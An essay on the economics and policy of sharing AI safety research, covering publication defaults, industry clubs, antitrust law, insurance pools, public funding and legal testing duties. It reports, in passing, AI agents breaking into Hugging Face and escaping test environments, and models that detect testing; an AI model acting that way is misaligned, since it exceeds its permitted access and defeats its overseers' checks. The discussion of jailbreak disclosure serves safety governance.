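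Whether caution slows a lab depends on what the lab does. Delaying a model loses time, and Anthropic has reportedly postponed training its next one to work on safeguards. Refusing contracts costs money. After a dispute with the US defence department, Anthropic received a "supply chain risk" designation that restricted federal contractors' use of its products. Neither setback came from adopting a published method. Some published methods, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, make products better and probably help a lab compete.

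A reckless lab is probably more dangerous than a cautious one with an equally capable model. When the reckless lab is months behind, which lab is more dangerous depends on the type of danger. The reckless lab's model may be the easiest for a criminal to misuse, while a more capable model at a cautious lab poses a greater risk of escaping human control.

Adoption is also uneven, though not uneven enough for the argument to hold. Reckless labs have little reason to adopt a method that makes their models slower or less useful, but they have much less reason to reject a free filter or a training method that improves the product. If a trailing lab would invest nothing in safety anyway, it is likely to adopt only these last two kinds of safety research.

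Even if all its premises are true, the argument is a poor reason to keep research secret. A leader that withholds a safety method still uses it and bears any loss of speed. Its followers can't use the method even if they want to, so adoption becomes more uneven. People who make the argument generally want governments to enforce safety rules on everyone, and they want more money for policy work. Such rules would work better with open research, because a follower can't comply by using a method it has never seen.

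### What to publish, by type of work

A single publication rule for all safety research would be a mistake because the drawbacks and benefits of publishing differ too much between kinds of research. The defaults below assume that some trailing developers would invest nothing in safety research if they had to do it themselves.

| Type of work | Default | What to hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Training methods and filters | Publish | Details that mainly make models more capable |
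| Tests | Publish the design, the software and sample tasks | A fresh set of tasks, and hazardous questions |
| Attack details | Warn affected developers, then publish after a fix | Working attacks that nobody can fix |
| Risk policies | Publish in full | Security details that would help an intruder |
| Failure reports | Publish promptly, even without a solution | Private data and instructions for repeating an attack |

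Leading labs should be most willing to publish methods, because methods save trailing developers the most work and can improve models whose developers would never have funded the research. Scalable oversight is a hard case because it can also make models more capable. A leading lab could publish evidence that a form of oversight catches deception, with enough detail to reproduce the result on a small model, but withhold the settings that make its largest training runs efficient. Withholding them would also slow down trailing developers that wanted to use the method for safety, so the lab should do it only when the capability gain is large.

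Trailing developers need safety tests they can run during development, but outside evaluators need tasks that no developer has trained on. A leading lab can serve both groups by publishing half of a test and keeping the other half private, as long as somebody pays to replace the private half when it leaks.

How much to publish about an attack depends on whether anyone can still fix the model. For open-weight models, a researcher can usually publish the general type of weakness and how often the attack worked, but leave out the exact prompts. That gives a trailing developer enough to test its next model, though a skilled attacker may be able to work out the prompts.

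Companies should publish their risk policies, because the policies contain almost nothing that would help a competitor build more capable models, and outsiders can't hold a company to a promise they haven't read. The same goes for the test results a company uses to show that it has kept the promise. If some of those results would speed up competitors, as Anthropic says of METR's evidence, the company can redact them from the public version but should let an independent reviewer see everything and state what is missing.

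A company has more reason to hide reports of its failures than any other safety research, and these reports may be the easiest for a trailing developer to use. A developer that reads how another company's agents escaped from a test can check its own test environment the same week. General Motors shows what can happen when a company keeps such knowledge to itself. It knew that a faulty ignition switch could shut off the engine and disable the airbags while a car was moving, but it took about ten years to recall the 2.5 million affected vehicles. It eventually paid compensation for 399 claims, including 124 deaths.

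## Ways to share the cost of safety research

A leading lab that publishes a safety method pays the full cost of developing it, however many rivals use it. Other developers could share the cost of keeping safety research open by funding new research or by doing the testing and adapting that every model needs. This would be better than keeping methods secret, which would recover little of the money and leave some models less safe.

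### The Frontier Model Forum

The leading labs already share some costs through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit founded in 2023. Its *Membership* page lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. These companies pay for the Forum through fees and supply its board, according to its *Our mission* page.

In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed to exchange some safety information privately. According to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing* page, the exchange covers attempts to break into or tamper with models, abilities that could cause large-scale harm, and flaws such as jailbreaks. In economic terms, the shared information is a club good. Felstead notes in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) that very little is public about how the exchange works.

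Many trailing developers have models capable enough for them to join the Forum. The Forum counts a model as "frontier" if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months, so a developer four to eight months behind the leaders should normally qualify. The other conditions are harder to meet. A member must publish guidelines for assessing severe risks, show that its safety process can delay a release, support outside research, and help fund the Forum for at least three years. DeepSeek's December policy might satisfy the first two of these conditions.

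The Forum therefore keeps out companies that do little safety work, the ones that most need its information. It has a good reason, because a careless member could leak a working jailbreak. But if three developers have safety levels of 9, 9 and 0, raising the first two to 10 leaves the third at 0. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) notes that Elon Musk's SpaceXAI is not a member either, nor is any start-up or smaller company.

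A rival club, the Open Secure AI Alliance, formed in July 2026 after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Uko (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic absent from Nvidia-led Open Secure AI Alliance* that more than 30 companies joined the alliance, which the chip maker Nvidia leads, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not. The Emirati company G42 has also joined, according to Combs (2026) in *UAE's G42 joins Open Secure AI Alliance started by Nvidia*. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic published about 90% of the safety papers in the Future of Life Institute's count, so trailing developers may end up in a different club from the labs they could learn the most from.

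### The September talks and antitrust law

In September 2026 OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said his company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that he spoke three days after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging restraint in developing the most advanced systems.

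By the end of the month, the three companies were reportedly planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI modelled on FINRA (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). FINRA is a private body, funded by American stockbrokers, that writes and enforces rules for them. It works partly because most brokers must join and a government agency supervises it. Without those features, an AI version would depend on trailing developers joining voluntarily, and the leading labs could write rules that their own products already met.

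Cooperation of this kind may also be illegal. American antitrust law limits agreements between competitors because companies can use them to raise prices or hold back products. Lehane said the three companies needed no waiver and compared their work to airlines helping each other with safety. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that Amodei was less confident and asked the US government to "mediate or at least enable" such cooperation. Six days after Lehane spoke, Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported a suit accusing the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development. The suit concerns the alleged slowdown rather than shared research, but it gives company lawyers reason to worry about both.

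As Lawfare argues, the mere perception that antitrust enforcers might act can deter cautious companies from sharing research. It is hard to say how much sharing this has prevented. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only ones already released. The International Center for Law & Economics cites a suggestion that antitrust concerns may limit joint work on unreleased models, though commercial secrecy would have the same effect.

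According to Just Security, the Forum's director, Chris Meserole, testified that members had been cautious even about discussing how to detect distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it. The article adds that the government withdrew its general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in late 2024. Its writers advised the sponsors of a bill meant to fix the problem, so they aren't neutral.

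ProMarket warns that a safety coalition could become a front for a cartel, and recommends that companies ask the Justice Department to review their plans in advance. Just Security replies that such reviews often take months, which is too slow for a newly discovered flaw.

The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, a 2026 U.S. Senate bill, would let companies exchange information, software, hardware, data and staff to deal with listed risks, such as weapons development and loss of control over AI. They could also agree to delay a model if they told the Justice Department first. A company sued under antitrust law would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and that no more than an insubstantial part of its conduct had a purpose other than dealing with those risks.

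The exemption could be valuable to a small American follower. Felstead suggests that labs could pool computing power for safety work, which would help smaller ones run tests they can't afford. But the purpose test might exclude dual-use research such as scalable oversight, which makes models more capable as well as safer. A company that shared such research could struggle to prove that the capability benefit was insubstantial.

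The exemption would help Chinese followers much less. The first risk it lists is the theft, distillation or dangerous development of AI by China and three other countries, or by entities they control. Leaders would be legally protected when they work together to block distillation, and Chinese developers would mostly be the target of that cooperation. The bill also doesn't require anyone to share research. Senators had secured an exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in 2026, according to Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. But in mid-September, Claims Journal called the odds of any AI proposal passing that year slim.

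### Insurance pools

Trout would bring developers together by requiring them to insure against catastrophic accidents, which ordinary policies usually exclude. He favours a single specialised insurer for a few major developers, ideally a mutual, which its customers own.

In the earlier example, a method costs 10 and is worth 4 to each of five developers. If that benefit comes from fewer accidents, a mutual insurer covering all five would save 20 in claims by spending 10 on the method. It could charge each member 2 to cover the cost, leaving each 2 better off.

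If membership were voluntary, a developer could leave, save the 2 and still read the published method. The other four would then have to pay 2.5 each and would have the same reason to leave. With only two members left, each would pay 5 for a benefit of 4, and the project would collapse. Compulsory membership prevents this by making all five developers pay for the research they benefit from, so the spillover no longer discourages it.

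An insurer can also make its customers apply existing research. It can inspect them, charge careless ones more, or refuse cover to a developer that skips a standard test. This matters most for companies with few assets, because they can't lose more than they own. Suppose a small developer has assets of 50 and a 1% chance each year of causing a disaster that costs 1,000. The expected harm is 10 a year, but the developer's own expected loss is only 0.5. A safeguard that halves the risk saves the public 5 a year and the developer 0.25. If the developer must buy full cover at a premium equal to the expected harm, the same safeguard saves it 5, so its b in the economic model would rise twentyfold.

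That premium would also use up a fifth of the developer's assets every year. A strict requirement could therefore drive small followers out of the market instead of making them safer, and leaders that controlled the mutual might welcome their exit. A regulator would have to watch how the mutual treated its smaller members.

Insurance can also make companies less careful, since someone else pays for the damage. Trout's research found insurers that underpriced risks to win customers, and others that encouraged box-ticking or helped clients hide information. A single mutual would have no competitor to undercut. He would also ban pure captives, which are insurers owned by the one company they cover. Captives would leave each developer paying for its own research again.

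A country can impose such a requirement only on companies that need its market. A Chinese lab that posts its weights for anyone to download could ignore an American requirement. The lab could still read whatever the mutual published, at no extra cost to the members, but no inspector would check its work and it would have no premium to reduce.

### Public and philanthropic funding

Research grants are simpler to arrange and already exist. The Frontier Model Forum's founding members set up a joint fund with several philanthropies, worth more than $10 million according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. The fund pays independent researchers and had made two rounds of grants by the time of the Forum's *AI Safety Fund* update.

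The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project is larger. Business Today (2026) reports that a contribution from OpenAI, about a fifth of the total, brought its funding to more than £27 million ($34 million). Griffin (2026) reports in *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams* that over 800 applicants from 42 countries competed for the first 60 grants, and that the winning teams work in eight countries. The average grant is about £450,000. More than nine in ten applicants were turned down, so a bigger budget would probably have funded additional useful research, even though not all of the rejected projects can have been good.

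The sums are tiny by the industry's standards. The whole Alignment Project costs about 0.14% of $25 billion, Astral Codex Ten's low estimate for the cost of training GPT-6. Trailing developers can read the results wherever they are based, without having to contribute.

A levy would make trailing developers contribute to the cost of safety research. If a government charged every developer that sells in its market 0.1% of its training costs, a $25 billion training run would raise $25 million and a $50 million run would raise $50,000. Small developers would pay very little, whereas the fixed costs of testing burden them most. But a levy, like an insurance requirement, would miss developers abroad that give their model weights away.

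Government institutes also do testing that trailing developers might otherwise pay for. CAISI and AISI have examined models from DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot. This could lead a company to do fewer tests of its own, particularly if it waits for the official result. That is less likely when the institutes publish weaknesses that the company would rather have found first.

### What rival states could share

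Governments could also share research with each other. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, considers how far AI safety can be treated as a public good between countries. Its contributors include researchers from Oxford, Tsinghua University and Concordia AI, so it isn't only a Western view.

A powerful state may pay for safety research even if nobody else does. In the radio station example, Bob would not pay 150 for a station worth 100 to him, but he would if it were worth 160. Economists call a group with such a member a privileged group. The United States or China might gain enough from preventing an AI catastrophe to fund the research alone, and other countries would benefit too.

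Blomquist and colleagues warn that some safety measures make models more capable and others work only on models that are already advanced, so governments hesitate to share them with military rivals. A sensible test for whether to share research on a topic is how much it would help a rival build stronger models or attack existing ones.

By that test, rivals can safely share incident reports, ways to keep agents inside a test environment, tests of whether a model accepts shutdown, and definitions of unacceptable risk. Sharing them helps prevent accidents that could harm both sides and reveals little about how to train a better model. States should be more careful about sharing research on scalable oversight, and should not share working jailbreaks or hazardous biology questions. Much of what the Forum's members exchange would therefore be unsuitable to share with Chinese labs, even if politics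 allowed it.

Some sharing on the safer topics happens without a treaty. Chinese evaluators already use American tests, and DeepSeek's policy covers most of the risks in the EU code. Formal pledges are easier to sign than to enforce. In November 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed President Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety, which promises shutdown mechanisms. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the French group CeSIA says the pledge lacks enforcement power. Blomquist and colleagues also acknowledge that describing safety as everyone's responsibility can make the leading developers less accountable for their own models.

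### Legal duties to test and report

A law can require every developer to test its own models, whether it invented the tests or copied them. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate those models, reduce severe risks and report serious incidents. As adopted, the Act lets the European Commission fine providers that don't comply, starting in August 2026, by up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Felstead credits these requirements with raising the minimum level of safety practices.

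The Act applies to any company, including American and Chinese ones, that offers such a model in the EU, and open-weight models are not exempt. Mistral and DeepSeek therefore have the same duties as OpenAI if their models qualify. Enforcement is harder against a developer with no European office or revenue.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on disclosure. Developers of the largest models must publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a risk policy and follow it, or face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Each company writes its own policy, so a follower could copy a leader's, but it would then have to follow it.

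Both laws use the amount of computation in training to decide which models to cover, and this could exempt the followers that do the least. The EU presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, while SB 53 starts at 10²⁶. A common estimate of training computation is

6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and D is the number of training tokens. A model with 50 billion active parameters and 30 trillion tokens would need about 9 × 10²⁴ operations. That is just below the European threshold and less than a tenth of the Californian one, yet an efficient developer might get a dangerous model out of it, especially by distilling a stronger one. The European Commission can also designate a model because of its capabilities, which partly closes this gap.

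The United States has no equivalent federal law. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require audits and transparency reports from frontier developers (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, describe a November revision of the FRONTIER Act that would set a federal floor for AI legislation. California unveiled proposals that month for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside labs.

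China regulates AI heavily, but on SemiAnalysis's reading, none of its requirements depend on how capable a model is. If that is right, a Chinese developer can comply with domestic rules without testing whether its model could help someone make a weapon. China's planned AI law could change this, and it would affect more of the prominent trailing developers than any American or European rule.

Legal duties can also lead companies to produce paperwork without making their systems safer. A company might run an easy public test, report a good score and do nothing more. Regulators could limit this by requiring some tests the developer hasn't seen, from an evaluator it doesn't choose.

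### Paying for research and getting developers to use it

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who gets access | Followers outside the US | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company club | Members | Mostly members | Excluded from the Forum, some in Nvidia's alliance | Leaves out careless developers |
| Compulsory insurance mutual | Insured developers | Members, or everyone if it publishes | Only if they need the market | Premiums may exclude small developers |
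| Research fund | Taxpayers, companies and donors | Everyone | Yes, as readers | Nobody has to use the results |
| Sharing between states | Each state | Participating states | Yes, if their governments agree | Rivals fear helping each other's capabilities |
| Duty to test and report | Each developer | Regulators, and the public in part | Yes, if the law can reach them | Thresholds and weak enforcement |

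Research funds produce new knowledge most directly, while legal duties are the most direct way to make developers apply it. A compulsory mutual could do both, but no country has created one for AI. Clubs mainly spread existing knowledge among companies that already do a good deal of safety work.

Funding and duties also make each other more effective. In the economic model, when published research multiplies the reluctant follower's work, the follower puts in 0.3 units of effort and reaches a safety level of 1.5. A law that required 1 unit would raise the level to 5. If the leaders published nothing, the same law would yield a level of only 1.

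Safety requirements would probably do more than another research fund to make trailing developers' current models safer, because some of these companies don't appear to run even the tests they can already download. More funding would help most with problems that no developer can solve by copying existing work, such as how to test a model that can detect when it is being tested.
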